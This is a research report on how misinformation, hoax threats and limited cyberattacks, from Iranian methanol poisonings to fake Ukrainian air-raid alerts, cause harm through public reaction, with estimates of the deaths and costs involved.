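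It is hard to say how much of this was due to false information. Vora (2004), in *Living with the Plagues*, recalls working as a hospital intern when a roomful of people with handkerchiefs over their faces begged for tetracycline. But tetracycline treats plague, and leaving a city where people are dying of it is not obviously foolish. Foreign governments also did much of the economic damage in response to official case reports.

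The link between false belief and death is more direct in Iran. Early in 2020, a rumour spread there that drinking alcohol could prevent or cure COVID-19. Iran bans alcohol for most of its people, and bootleggers sold some people methanol, which is poisonous. Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues wrote in *Double trouble* (2020) that such claims had "seemingly triggered" the poisonings.

Later figures make the rumour look less important. *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality* covers 795 adults admitted to 13 poison-treatment centres with methanol poisoning from February to June 2020, of whom 84 died. Most of the patients, 653 (82%), had been drinking for pleasure, while 25 (3%) had swallowed hand sanitiser to prevent or cure COVID-19. Patients had good reason to hide recreational drinking, so 82% is unlikely to be a large overestimate. If the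 sanitiser drinkers died at the same rate as the other patients, they account for only two or three of the 84 deaths.

The rumour may have killed others indirectly, by raising demand for alcohol until recreational drinkers could find only methanol. But *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* describes another way this could have happened. Frightened people bought up the disinfectants, then turned to ethanol as a substitute, and profiteers passed off methanol as ethanol. Alcohol does disinfect hands, so if this explanation is right, some of the deaths began with true information. To choose between the two explanations, researchers would need to know why people were buying the extra alcohol.

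### Ebola and mistrust in eastern Congo

More than 25 health workers died in attacks during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, according to Geo News' *Ebola patients flee in attacks on Congo health facilities, hobbling response* (2026). Some attackers believed the outbreak was a hoax, and others were angry that they couldn't bury their relatives. But militias carried out many of the attacks for political or financial gain, which didn't require them to believe Ebola was a hoax.

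Vinck and colleagues surveyed the population in September 2018, early in the outbreak. According to *On the coloniality of global public health*, they concluded that people were refusing care and vaccines because they did not believe in the virus. The article criticizes journalists, officials and scholars for then turning this finding into a "narrative of mistrust", which blamed the spread of the disease on its victims' false beliefs. The criticism is partly justified. A single survey can show that doubters are less willing to take a vaccine, but some of them might have refused it even if they had believed in the virus.

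Even the amount of mistrust was uncertain. In the survey by Vinck and colleagues, 61.5% of people trusted health workers and 63.3% would have accepted an Ebola vaccine. A second survey, *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area*, put these figures at 83% and 85% for North Kivu province. Only 2% of its respondents thought witchcraft spread the disease. *Local perspectives on Ebola during its tenth outbreak in DR Congo* found belief in conspiracy theories even among political leaders and the highly educated.

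*Disinformation and Epidemics* reports that misinformation was a key driver of continued transmission in this outbreak, but that there was no evidence of a concerted disinformation campaign. Any resulting deaths therefore count as harm that occurs without a hostile operation.

Congo declared another Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026, this time of the rare Bundibugyo virus. By the end of November, the government had counted 12,254 cases and at least 6,025 deaths (Kitsa Musayi, 2026, *Deaths in Congo’s Ebola outbreak reach 6,000 as health workers endure attacks*). Park, Nguyen and colleagues were in two of the worst-hit towns from the first weeks. In *How mistrust emerged in real time in the Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), they report that people generally accepted that Ebola existed but suspected responders of exaggerating it, or even spreading it, for money. "Ebola is a business",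 people said. Corruption during the 2018–2020 response had given them some grounds for suspicion.

Smartphones had also become much more common since 2018. Rumours now often went viral on social media before people repeated them in conversation, and some of the material was AI-generated. Park and colleagues describe how frightened patients stay away from treatment centres until it is too late, and how their deaths there convince others to stay away. But they were reporting what they saw in the field and did not measure how many deaths the rumours caused, or how many of those would not have happened without AI.

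Some of the harm from attacks on hospitals is easier to count. On 23 May, attackers burned isolation tents at the hospital in Mongbwalu, and 18 patients fled. Test results were back for four of them, one of whom had Ebola. Seven more patients escaped during further attacks the next day, and a critically ill patient died while fleeing. Geo News reports that the attackers wanted the bodies of the dead for burial, and that relatives of a religious leader who had died of Ebola had mobilised some of them. They might have attacked even if they had accepted the diagnosis. False beliefs seem to have mattered more at Rwampara two days earlier. Families there disputed that their relatives had died of Ebola, and a crowd set fire to several tents when the hospital refused to release the bodies, according to *Protesters attack Ebola treatment center, burn shelter in eastern DR Congo* (Tasamba, 2026).

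Most of the 6,025 deaths had other causes too. There is no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus, so rumours can't be causing deaths by putting people off one. WHO considers armed conflict one of the biggest obstacles to containing the outbreak (Cullinan, 2026, *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response*). UN responders said in November that attacks by armed groups were preventing health teams from tracing contacts and burying the dead safely (Nkosi, 2026, *Armed attacks hinder Ebola response in eastern DR Congo, UN says*). If gunmen keep a team out of a village, the team will miss cases there whatever the villagers believe.

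### Two deliberate operations

Soviet intelligence ran a long campaign to blame the United States for AIDS. In 1983, an Indian newspaper with Soviet links printed an anonymous letter claiming that the American military had created the disease, and from 1985 Soviet media spread the story around the world. Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, acknowledged the campaign in 1992.

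The campaign's effect on the epidemic is unknown. People who thought AIDS was an American weapon might have distrusted American advice about condoms, but they might also have been more anxious to protect themselves. Many Black Americans had reasons for suspicion unrelated to Moscow's campaign. For decades, US government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis.

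The case of the forged email before the riot in the Ukrainian town of Novi Sanzhary in February 2020 is almost the reverse. We know roughly what happened after the email, but not who sent it. The government was bringing 72 evacuees from Wuhan to a sanatorium in the town for quarantine, and all of them had tested negative for the coronavirus. BuzzFeed News' *Coronavirus Rumors Tore This Small Town Apart* reports that residents set up a group on the messaging app Viber at 10:16 p.m. on 19 February. Its first message claimed that 50 infected people were on their way. Overnight, residents put up barricades and blocked access to the sanatorium.

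The email went out the next day, nine minutes before the plane landed, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. It appeared to come from the health ministry and reported five confirmed cases in Ukraine, which had none. Two hours later, officials announced that it was fake. That evening, residents fought the police and threw stones at the evacuees' buses. Nine officers were injured, and police arrested 24 people.

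The email can't have caused the barricades, which were already there. It may have made the evening more violent, and BuzzFeed News says that it brought tensions to boiling point. But the sight of armoured vehicles had also convinced people that the evacuees must be dangerous, and the sentence that the Institute for the Study of War quotes from the email places the five cases in Kyiv, Lviv and Kharkiv, not among the evacuees. The operation probably caused much less than all of the evening's violence, and possibly none of it.

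The Institute for the Study of War blames "likely Russian actors". The prime minister at the time spoke of an "information war" inside and outside the country, according to Current Time. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, claimed in the headline of a statement that it had identified the organisers, but it named nobody in the text. It said only that the sender used a foreign mail service and faked the ministry's address. Anybody can use a foreign mail service, so this is weak evidence of Russian involvement, although Russia had an obvious motive.

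### Where Canada's 2,800 deaths come from

The Council of Canadian Academies estimated deaths from misinformation by simulating the pandemic in Canada from 1 March to 30 November 2021. The calculation has four main steps:

1. About 15% of people aged 12 and over were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. The model divides them equally into the "reluctant" and the "refusing", with about 2.1 million people in each group.
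2. In a poll from August 2021, 34% of reluctant people and 73% of refusers agreed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. That comes to about 2.25 million people. (The simulation itself gives 2.35 million.)
3. The model assumes that, without this belief, every one of them would have got vaccinated as soon as they could.
4. It then applies the lower risks of infection and death among vaccinated people. Deaths fall from 7,900 to 5,100, a difference of 2,800.

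The third step is the weakest. The Council acknowledges that its model assumes, but does not establish, that the belief caused the hesitancy. People who refused the vaccine also tended to distrust doctors, and reluctant people preferred to avoid vaccines in general, so many might have stayed unvaccinated for those reasons. The poll question is also broad, because someone can think the news exaggerated COVID-19 without believing anything clearly false. The Council cites an experiment in which misleading images reduced people's stated willingness to get vaccinated by about 6%, but what people say just after seeing an image is only a rough guide to what they will do.

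If only half of the believers would otherwise have got vaccinated, the deaths due to the belief fall proportionally to 1,400. If only a quarter would have, they fall to 700. Counting these deaths as reaction harm, the amplification factor falls from about 1.5 (7,900/5,100) to 1.2 (7,900/6,500) in the half case. The Council reported that its results stayed within roughly 10% of the average when it varied infection rates, vaccination rates and costs by 10%. It didn't vary the share of believers who would otherwise have got vaccinated, so that range excludes the effect of the most doubtful number.

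The model itself would probably not give 1,400, because deaths in it don't rise in proportion to the number of people persuaded. The Council also ran a scenario in which nobody believed that officials were covering up harm from vaccines, and another in which everybody accepted vaccination:

| Scenario | Additional people vaccinated | Deaths avoided | Deaths avoided per 100,000 additional people |
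| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody thinks COVID-19 is a hoax or exaggerated | 2,350,000 | 2,800 | 119 |
| Nobody believes in a cover-up | 3,233,000 | 2,900 | 90 |
| Everybody accepts vaccination | 4,328,000 | 3,000 | 69 |

Vaccinating nearly 2 million more people than in the first scenario avoids only another 200 deaths. This is odd, because the model assumes each belief is equally common at every age, so those 2 million should include many old people at high risk. The most likely explanation is timing. In all three scenarios, willing people get a dose as soon as one is available, oldest first, whereas the baseline follows the real pace of vaccination. The scenarios do not differ from one another until mid-July. Some of the 2,800 deaths may therefore have occurred because willing people were vaccinated slowly. The Council acknowledges that logistical problems left some doses unused that spring.

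Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The model doesn't simulate transmission, so it leaves out the infections that vaccinated people would have avoided passing on, and official figures probably missed some COVID-19 deaths. The true number could be above 2,800 or far below it. I trust the estimate as evidence that refusing or delaying vaccination killed many Canadians, but not as a count of deaths caused by false information.

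### An operation timed to a deliberate release

The Canadian estimate covers false beliefs from every source, including celebrities, politicians and neighbours, so it doesn't measure the deaths that a hostile operation would add. If an operation had persuaded one in twenty of the believers, and half of those people would otherwise have got vaccinated, it would account for 70 of the 2,800 deaths, assuming deaths are proportional to the number of people who went unvaccinated because of false beliefs.

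The estimate suggests that an operation could do serious harm without convincing most of the public, because believers made up only about 7% of people aged 12 and over in the model. Much of the harm also came from delay, so a false story could cause deaths even if people stopped believing it after a few weeks.

But Canadians had more than a year to form their views about COVID-19, while people exposed to a deliberate release might have only days to decide about treatment. Seeing their neighbours fall ill could make them more willing to accept treatment. In Congo, though, deaths in treatment centres made people more suspicious.

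The harm from false information would also depend heavily on the disease. If a vaccine or drug works well, persuading people to refuse it could kill many of them. If there isn't one, as with Bundibugyo virus, the main danger is that people will hide the sick and bury the dead unsafely. In eastern Congo, people were doing both within weeks without any known hostile campaign, so an attacker there could have exploited plenty of existing suspicion but might have added little to it.

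## Can a false report or a limited cyberattack set off a costly public reaction?

False beliefs about Ebola and COVID-19 had weeks or months to spread before they did most of their harm. But a false report of a bombing can move share prices within two minutes, and a ransom demand on an office computer can leave petrol stations empty within a few days. The costs vary enormously, and the largest public reaction described below followed accurate news of a cyberattack, without any hostile message.

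### Fabricated reports of attacks

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, reported two explosions at the White House and said Barack Obama was injured. Hackers had taken over the account, and a group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about 0.9% in roughly three minutes, which took about $136 billion off the companies' combined value. AP and the White House quickly denied the story. Prices recovered within minutes, and the index ended the day higher than it had begun. The report was easier to believe because two bombs had exploded at the Boston Marathon eight days earlier.

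Almost nobody lost the $136 billion often quoted as the cost of the hoax. An investor who didn't trade during those minutes was no poorer afterwards. Suppose that others sold $2 billion of shares during the dip, at prices that were on average 0.5% too low. They would have lost $10 million, and the buyers would have gained the same amount. That is a transfer between investors, and it is thousands of times smaller than $136 billion.

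On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts, including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed, shared a picture, probably made with AI, that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500 fell by at most 0.3% and recovered within minutes, apparently before the local fire department had publicly denied the explosion. Share prices often move that much for no obvious reason, so the picture may not have caused all of the dip. The 2013 report had no picture but moved the market at least three times as far, probably because it came from a news agency's real account. These two cases suggest that hijacking a trusted account helps a hoaxer more than generating a convincing image does.

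The hackers who broke into Poland's state news agency, PAP, also used a trusted name. On 31 May 2024, nine days before Poland voted in the European elections, PAP's service carried a false report that Poland would call up 200,000 people from 1 July and send them to Ukraine. PAP cancelled the story within minutes, and cancelled it again when it reappeared about twenty minutes later. Polish ministers blamed Russia, which denied involvement. There were no reports of men leaving the country or of crowds at recruiting offices. The supposed call-up was a month away, so frightened readers had plenty of time to check the story, and other newsrooms checked it almost at once.

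A fake can take longer to disprove when someone has to check the site in person. In December 2025, a picture of a damaged bridge, probably AI-generated, stopped trains at Lancaster for an hour and a half.

### The bomb hoaxes of autumn 2026

False bomb threats spread across Europe in October and November 2026, forcing thousands of institutions to decide whether to search for a bomb. The threats began on 19 October with emails to about 300 schools in Northern Ireland, at least 33 in Scotland and around 25 Bulgarian institutions, mostly in healthcare. After two quiet weeks, the senders began targeting flights. A threat on 2 November diverted a Wizz Air flight from London to Sofia, and threats the next day targeted seven more flights and a cruise ship off Greece.

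Thursday 5 November was the worst day for airlines. The Greek news site Enikos cites a count of at least 27 threatened flights, and the Israeli news site Davar cites a count of 14 emergency landings. Fighter jets escorted several planes. France sent warplanes to intercept an Aer Lingus flight from Dublin to Rome because, according to the prime minister's office, the pilot had not cooperated as expected. The plane landed at a military air base with 151 passengers and six crew on board.

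Airlines had scheduled about 27,400 flights in Europe that day, so the hoaxers threatened roughly one in a thousand. The European air traffic authority said the threats caused minimal disruption overall, according to ABC News' *What to know about the hoax bomb threats that targeted flights* (2026). That description is fair for the network as a whole, but not for the experience of passengers on the Aer Lingus flight.

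Newsrooms received threats next. On 6 November the Irish broadcaster RTE evacuated its headquarters, and some of its programmes briefly went off air. The largest wave, on 11 November, reached about 6,300 schools in Italy, 1,000 in Scotland, 300 in Northern Ireland and about 300 in the Republic of Ireland. More than 3,700 Italian schools received threats the following day, according to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026). The Reuters tally of more than 8,000 hoaxes seems to leave out this second Italian wave, since the earlier waves already add up to a little over 8,000. Including it brings the total closer to 12,000. On 23 November, about 450 German schools and several Danish ones received similar emails.

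Nobody has published a full estimate of the costs. Philip Baum, an aviation security specialist at Coventry University, told AP that each disrupted flight could cost an airline as much as $250,000, because crews run out of legal working hours and passengers miss their connections. Reuters reports that more than 50 flights received threats between 2 and 6 November. At that maximum, 50 flights would have cost airlines $12.5 million. The true figure is probably lower, since some landed at their destinations and left again after a search. Governments paid separately for the fighter jets.

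The schools mainly lost teaching time, and some parents had to leave work. If 300 Italian schools with 500 pupils each evacuated and lost four hours of teaching, pupils lost 600,000 hours in total. The number of schools comes from an early press count, and the figures for pupils and hours are guesses. Even 300 evacuations would be only about 5% of the Italian schools that received a threat on 11 November.

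Travellers seem to have stayed calm. At Rome's airport, a 19-year-old who had just flown in from Kenya told AP that she wasn't scared of getting on a plane, though she thought that might change. A 54-year-old man found the threats "a little bit scary" but was still waiting for his flight to Colombia. We can't learn who stayed at home from a few interviews with people already at the airport. Airlines could find out by comparing cancellations and missed flights in the week after 5 November with those in the same week of other years.

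The public mostly didn't flee, so the harm came from safety procedures, which are easier to change than public fear. Czech police searched four planes although they did not find the threats credible. British pilots' representatives described a red, amber and green grading system meant to keep weak threats from grounding aircraft. Italy set up a technical group to write new procedures for schools and other targets, according to Xinhua's *How bomb threats are spooking Europe* (2026). According to a Japanese news summary, under the new Italian guidance, schools should not evacuate because of an unsupported email alone.

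By 23 November the authorities were reacting much less to the emailed bomb threats. Police in the German state of Thuringia urged schools to carry on as normal, and Danish police said there was no need to evacuate, according to HotNews.ro's *Alertă cu bombă în peste 450 de școli din Germania și Danemarca*. But more than ten Spanish schools had evacuated only the week before, so not everyone had learned to react less. Schools that learn to ignore these emails will also be slower to evacuate if a threat is ever real.

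#### Who sent them?

Nobody has established who was responsible. The October emails mentioned sharia law, while the November ones carried the name of Male State, a Russian anti-feminist group whose founder denies any involvement. The senders used hijacked email accounts, including one that had belonged to a graduate student in Taiwan. The cybersecurity company Mimecast found that the October and November emails went to almost all the same Scottish schools, which suggests a shared list of addresses. If the same sender was behind both waves, the change in stated cause suggests that both causes were probably pretexts.

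France's interior minister sees possible interference by Russia or other countries, and Spain's foreign minister has spoken of "hybrid aggression". Neither has published evidence. Ukrainian officials say suspected Russian mercenary hackers have used bomb threats before. That makes a Russian operation plausible, but it doesn't connect anyone to these emails.

Two earlier cases show that we can infer little about a sender from the number of targets. In September 2025, hundreds of Romanian schools, hospitals and other institutions received threats of bombs and massacres. Romanian authorities detained a 17-year-old pupil, whom they accuse of working with a 14-year-old girl to send the threats. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, announced progress in a separate case in *Breakthrough in case of mass bomb threats against schools*. A man from Dnipro in Ukraine allegedly threatened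 thousands of schools and other institutions from at least 2024. He fled to Belarus before police could question him, and they detained him when he returned to Ukraine in early September 2026, according to UA.News' *A suspect in the mass planting of mines at schools*. He is unlikely to have sent the new wave of emails, which began about six weeks later, in October. If one man could threaten thousands of schools, the autumn campaign could have been carried out without a state's involvement.

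### Colonial Pipeline: lost supply and hoarding

On 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom demand on a company computer. A criminal group called DarkSide had locked files on the business network, but there is no evidence that it reached the systems that control the flow of fuel. The company shut the pipeline down itself within about an hour, in case the infection spread. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on the evening of 12 May, after five and a half days.

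Even the lost supply was reaction harm, because a company's precaution caused it. The precaution was reasonable, since Colonial did not yet know how far the hackers had got. Drivers then responded to it by buying more petrol. GasBuddy, a firm that tracks fuel sales, estimated that drivers in five south-eastern states bought about 40% more on Monday 10 May than on the previous Monday. At the peak, about 16,000 stations had no petrol to sell.

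The best evidence that hoarding mattered comes from Florida, where stations also ran out even though the state gets most of its petrol by sea. However, some places in the north of the state depend on fuel trucked from terminals on the pipeline. On 12 May, a car in Homosassa caught fire shortly after its driver had filled four fuel containers, and one person was hurt.

Drivers can hoard fuel on this scale just by topping up their tanks early, without filling any containers. In a hypothetical region with 10 million cars, each with a 15-gallon tank, the tanks are half full on average on a normal day. If drivers start topping up early and the average rises to three quarters full, each car holds an extra 3.75 gallons on average, which comes to 37.5 million gallons for the region. If each car normally burns 1.3 gallons a day, the region uses 13 million gallons a day, so drivers have moved nearly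 three days' supply from the stations into their own tanks without driving more than usual.

To compare this with the lost supply, suppose that half of the region's petrol comes through the pipeline. A stoppage of five and a half days then removes 35.75 million gallons, slightly less than the topping up does. Suppose also that stations and local depots start with 45 million gallons in stock. (Both of these figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values.)

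| | Drain on stocks, million gallons | Left from 45 million gallons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline stops, drivers buy as usual | 35.75 | 9.25 |
| Pipeline runs, drivers top up | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Pipeline stops and drivers top up | 73.25 | 28.25 short |

In this example, the region would have had petrol left after either the stoppage or the topping up alone, but the two together use up its stocks. Writers on hybrid threats claim that combined tools do more harm than the same tools used separately. Here that happens because the first shock runs down the stocks that would have absorbed the second.

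Drivers make the shortage worse by topping up quickly. The stoppage reduces the stock by 6.5 million gallons a day, but drivers can top up as fast as they can reach a pump. If they all do so within two days, the stations run dry before the end of the second day. The stoppage alone would have used up less than a third of the stock by then.

No information operation accompanied the attack. Officials asked people not to hoard, and the news that frightened drivers was true. DarkSide said in a statement that it wanted money and had not meant to create problems for society. The episode therefore shows that a limited cyberattack can set off a large public reaction, but not how much a false message could have added. It might have added little where stations were already running out of fuel, but a rumour could have done more in a region the pipeline didn't serve, such as the Midwest.

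### Warm fridges in France

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration systems in about 700 French shops, and some fridges and freezers heated up to more than 50°C. Shops had to throw away food worth tens of millions of euros, according to a government cyber centre's report cited in TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking*. At least 15 fires broke out. On these figures, the attack probably cost more than all the hoax threats to aircraft the following month.

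A second wave in early November hit more than 100 sites across Europe, including refrigerators at French blood banks. Staff quickly noticed the change in temperature and moved some of the blood to other cold stores, according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). There were no serious consequences for the blood supply.

On 9 November, France blamed two units of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and prosecutors issued arrest warrants for three Iranians. Belgium made a similar accusation three days later. Iran calls the French accusations baseless. Nobody has established a connection with the bomb hoaxes, though Spain's foreign minister thinks they fit the same pattern.

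Press reports describe empty cabinets, boxes of spoiled food and angry ministers, but no queues, hoarding or boycott of the affected chains. Reporters would surely have noticed bare shelves across a whole city, but they could easily have missed a 10% rise in sales of tinned food, or customers switching to another supermarket for a fortnight. The chains have till records that would show whether either happened.

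There are good reasons to expect a weak reaction to the French food shortage. A shopper who found the freezers empty could usually walk to another shop, while a driver in North Carolina might pass six closed gas stations in a row. Shops restock perishable food every few days, so customers had no reason to think the country was running out. The shortage was also of frozen and chilled food, which people can hoard only if they have room in the freezer.

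It may also have helped that nobody claimed more attacks were coming. By the time France named a culprit, four weeks after the October attack, the shelves were full again. If a message on the first morning had threatened to spoil food across the country every week, some households would probably have bought extra tins, though we don't know how many.

### What experiments found about stress and attitudes

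Psychologists and political scientists have tested reactions to cyberattacks by showing people realistic but invented news reports. *Cyberterrorism* (2017), by Michael Gross, Daphna Canetti and Dana Vashdi of the University of Haifa, describes a series of such studies. Participants saw reports of attacks that killed people, or of attacks that only cost money or exposed data, and then answered questions about their anxiety, their sense of threat and the policies they favoured. Cyberattacks raised anxiety and feelings of insecurity, even when nobody died, and increased support for surveillance and a forceful government response. Researchers had found a similar pattern for bombings. In *How Cyberattacks Terrorize* (2017), Canetti and colleagues found that a simulated attack also raised levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, so the evidence doesn't rest only on self-reports.

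How the public wants to respond to a cyberattack depends heavily on whether it kills anyone. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed television reports of cyber and conventional attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only the cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained the link better than fear did. Most real cyberattacks kill nobody, but an information operation could try to provoke the same reaction by falsely claiming that a blackout had killed patients in intensive care. An experiment could test this by adding such a claim to the report of a harmless attack.

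After ransomware disrupted the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, in September 2020, Shandler and Gomez surveyed about 700 people for *The hidden threat of cyber-attacks* (2022). They found that exposure to the attack reduced confidence in the government.

These experiments are good evidence that cyberattacks upset people and can change what they tell a researcher a few minutes later. They are much weaker evidence that cyberattacks lead people to behave in ways that add to the harm, because nobody checked whether participants who felt anxious after a four-minute video then did anything such as buy extra petrol. Fear may also be the wrong thing to measure. Many of the drivers who queued for petrol in May 2021 were probably irritated rather than terrified, and queued because they realised the station might be empty the next day.

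### Why prices recover in minutes and shortages last for days

The false White House report changed only what traders believed. When AP denied it, they had a strong incentive to buy quickly, because those who bought before prices recovered made an easy profit. Their buying pushed prices back up without anyone having to repair or deliver anything.

A driver deciding whether to fill up has to think about other drivers as well as the pipeline. Suppose queuing takes $10 worth of her time and running out of petrol would cost her $100 in lost wages. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the stations will be empty when she next needs fuel, putting it off has an expected cost of $20, so she should queue. This is true even if she knows the pipeline will restart tomorrow, as long as she expects her neighbours to empty the stations tonight. Each person who joins the queue makes empty stations more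 likely. Even a true denial that everyone believes will therefore end the shortage only if it also convinces people that others will stay at home.

Higher prices could in principle have shortened the queues, since drivers with half a tank would have waited if petrol had doubled in price. But Tsvetanov and Slaria estimate in *The effect of the Colonial Pipeline shutdown on gasoline prices* (2021) that the shutdown raised prices in the affected areas by only about four cents a gallon. States had laws against raising prices in an emergency, and station owners have to face the same customers the following month. Keeping prices down is fairer to poor drivers, but it gives drivers no reason to leave petrol for people who need it more.

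Refilling the stations then takes time, because fuel moves through the Colonial pipeline at about five miles an hour and lorries have to carry it the rest of the way. Thousands of stations were still empty several days after the pipeline restarted.

Bank runs are like petrol queues, except that the authorities can get cash to a bank much faster than fuel to petrol stations. On 27 June 2014, after anonymous texts and emails claimed that Bulgaria's First Investment Bank was in trouble, depositors withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €400 million) within hours. The messages were believable because a week earlier the central bank had taken over another Bulgarian bank after a run and suspended its operations. The government arranged a credit line of 3.3 billion leva over the weekend, and the panic soon eased. In this case, more clearly than in any of the fabricated bombings, messages helped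 cause a large and costly reaction, though nobody can say how many depositors would have withdrawn their money anyway because of what had happened at the other bank.

Petrol stations can run out of fuel even when the original news is minor. On 23 September 2021, the oil company BP said it would have to temporarily close a handful of its British stations because it lacked lorry drivers. The refineries had plenty of fuel. Three days later, about two-thirds of the nearly 5,500 stations in the Petrol Retailers Association had run out, and on 4 October the government began sending soldiers to drive tankers.

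## What happens when public warnings are faked or emergency calls cannot get through?

British drivers in 2021 had to work out what BP's announcement meant for them. An official warning requires much less interpretation because it tells people to take shelter at once, and they may have no time to ask why. Warnings save lives because people trust them enough to act, but an intruder who takes over a warning system can exploit that trust.

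A false alert sends people to shelter from a danger that doesn't exist. A missing alert leaves them unaware of an approaching missile or fire. An overloaded emergency line keeps someone having a heart attack from getting an ambulance. A single break-in to a warning system can cause all three failures. The intruder sends a false alert, frightened people flood the emergency number with calls, and officials switch off the system, so it can't send real warnings.

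### The alert apps in Ukraine and Russia

Air Alert is an app that warns Ukrainians of missiles, drones and other threats. In 2023 it had more than 24 million downloads and over 6 million active users, according to ITnews' *Новий збір у "Повітряна тривога" для Повітряних сил від UNITED24 та Снайдера*. On the evening of 1 November 2026, intruders got into the interface that operators use to issue its alerts. They sent 122 false alerts in about seven minutes, according to Cybernews' *Hackers send fake nuclear attack alerts in Ukraine and Russia*.

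The first fake warning, at 10:47 p.m., announced a radiation threat in Kyiv. A minute later, a message in Russian began "Hi!" and told Ukrainians not to worry about an incoming Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Warnings of a chemical attack and of street fighting followed, and both told people not to go outside. Anyone who obeyed them during a real air raid would have stayed at home instead of going to shelter in an underground station.

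The air force denied the warnings on Telegram after 15 minutes, but the app took longer to correct them. Interaksyon's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026) reports that all-clear messages came "shortly afterwards". ABP Live's *Ukraine, Russia Report Cyberattack On Emergency Apps*, which relays the BBC, says they came at 11:53 p.m., 66 minutes after the first alert. The later time is more likely, because the governor of Ivano-Frankivsk region said a false air-raid alert there lasted until 11:57.

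The national alert system, Kyiv's street sirens and the city's own app kept working. However, Air Alert also feeds some loudspeakers and sirens, according to the Ukrainian news site NV. Quinn's *Ukrainian air alert app gives hoax radiation warning for Kyiv after 'cyber-attack'* reports that loudspeakers sounded across the Lviv region. (Hindustan Times' *Fake nuclear, chemical threat alerts flash as Russia, Ukraine report cyberattacks* places them in Kyiv, but city officials said the system there was working normally.) Someone in Lviv who heard the warning in the street and then saw it on a phone would have thought that two sources agreed, when both warnings came from the same intruders.

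People interviewed in Kyiv mostly described a brief fright. "I lay on my bed and wondered what was coming," a resident called Nina told the Guardian, as quoted in The News International's *Ukraine emergency app sends fake nuclear and chemical attack alerts*. A businessman told Reuters that he was surprised for a moment before he realised what had happened, and that the friends and relatives he checked on hadn't panicked either. These few interviews don't show how many people went to a shelter. Kyiv's underground counts the people in its stations during large raids, and a count from that night would be better evidence.

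The false warnings lasted about an hour, and the main functions were back within two hours. But the map that shows approaching drones and missiles was not fully restored until 13 November, twelve days later, after a security audit, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Users must now verify their identity through a government app to see targets on the map, though they can still get ordinary alerts without doing so.

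The Russian emergency ministry's app sent its false warning at 2:45 a.m. Moscow time on 2 November, about three hours after the first Ukrainian one. The warning went to 33 regions, and the ministry's regional channels on the messaging service Max repeated it. The ministry deleted those posts almost immediately and announced the hack half an hour later, according to Kommersant's *Жителям 33 регионов сообщили о ядерной угрозе после кибератаки на МЧС*. Sirens, text messages, television and radio were unaffected. The ministry told people to rely on its website, which had been unreachable for part of the night, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Falschmeldung Radioaktivität*.

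Few Russians are likely to have believed the message for long. It was full of obscenities, called the country's regions "swamps", and said that nuclear warheads were arriving on the P1-SUN, a small Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones. Many recipients were presumably asleep. Cybernews writes that the message reached millions, but according to The Insider, the ministry gave no number.

### Who broke in?

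Nobody has established who carried out either hack. Ukraine's air force blamed Russia and pointed out that the alerts were in Russian. The language is a good reason to think the alerts weren't official, because Ukrainian authorities have to use Ukrainian. But it is weak evidence about who wrote them, since many Ukrainians also know Russian and some of the alerts were in Ukrainian or bad English. A Russian Telegram channel linked to the security services said a group called Hitcore had claimed responsibility, but nobody has independently verified this, according to ETV Bharat's *Ukraine And Russia Report Fake Emergency Alerts After Cyberattack Targets Apps* (2026).

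UNN's *After fake alerts in Ukraine, someone hacked Russia’s Emergency Situations Ministry app* (2026) reports that Atesh, a pro-Ukrainian group, attributed the Russian hack to pro-Ukrainian hackers, again without independent confirmation. Retaliation is plausible, but three hours is a short time to find a way into a ministry's system, so the hackers may already have had access. A Ukrainian hacktivist told the BBC that hackers had previously left emergency alerts alone for moral reasons. Yet in February 2023, hacked Russian radio and television stations broadcast warnings to shelter from missiles, and in March others broadcast instructions to put on gas masks and take anti-radiation pills, according to The Independent's *Fake ‘nuclear bomb’ alert on TV and radio scares Russians* (2023).

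### What people did in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that included the words "This is not a drill". An employee of the state's emergency management agency had sent it during an exercise. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had no cancellation message ready. Three days later, the Japanese broadcaster NHK sent a false missile alert and corrected it within about five minutes.

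Hawaii's agency denied the alert on Twitter after 13 minutes, well before the 38-minute correction and slightly faster than Ukraine's air force did on Telegram. Ukraine's denial probably worked better because Ukrainians had spent years checking Telegram during air raids, whereas people in Hawaii had never had a real missile alert and had no such habit.

Most people in Hawaii tried to confirm the alert before doing anything else. DeYoung and colleagues (2019) surveyed 418 people online and found much of this checking, along with uncertainty about what to do. Some people sheltered in bathrooms or garages, and a video appeared to show adults lowering children into a storm drain. Murthy and colleagues (2019), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that Twitter users spent the 38 minutes asking whether the alert was real and passing it on. Afterwards, users complained that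 they hadn't known how to respond and that they no longer trusted the authorities.

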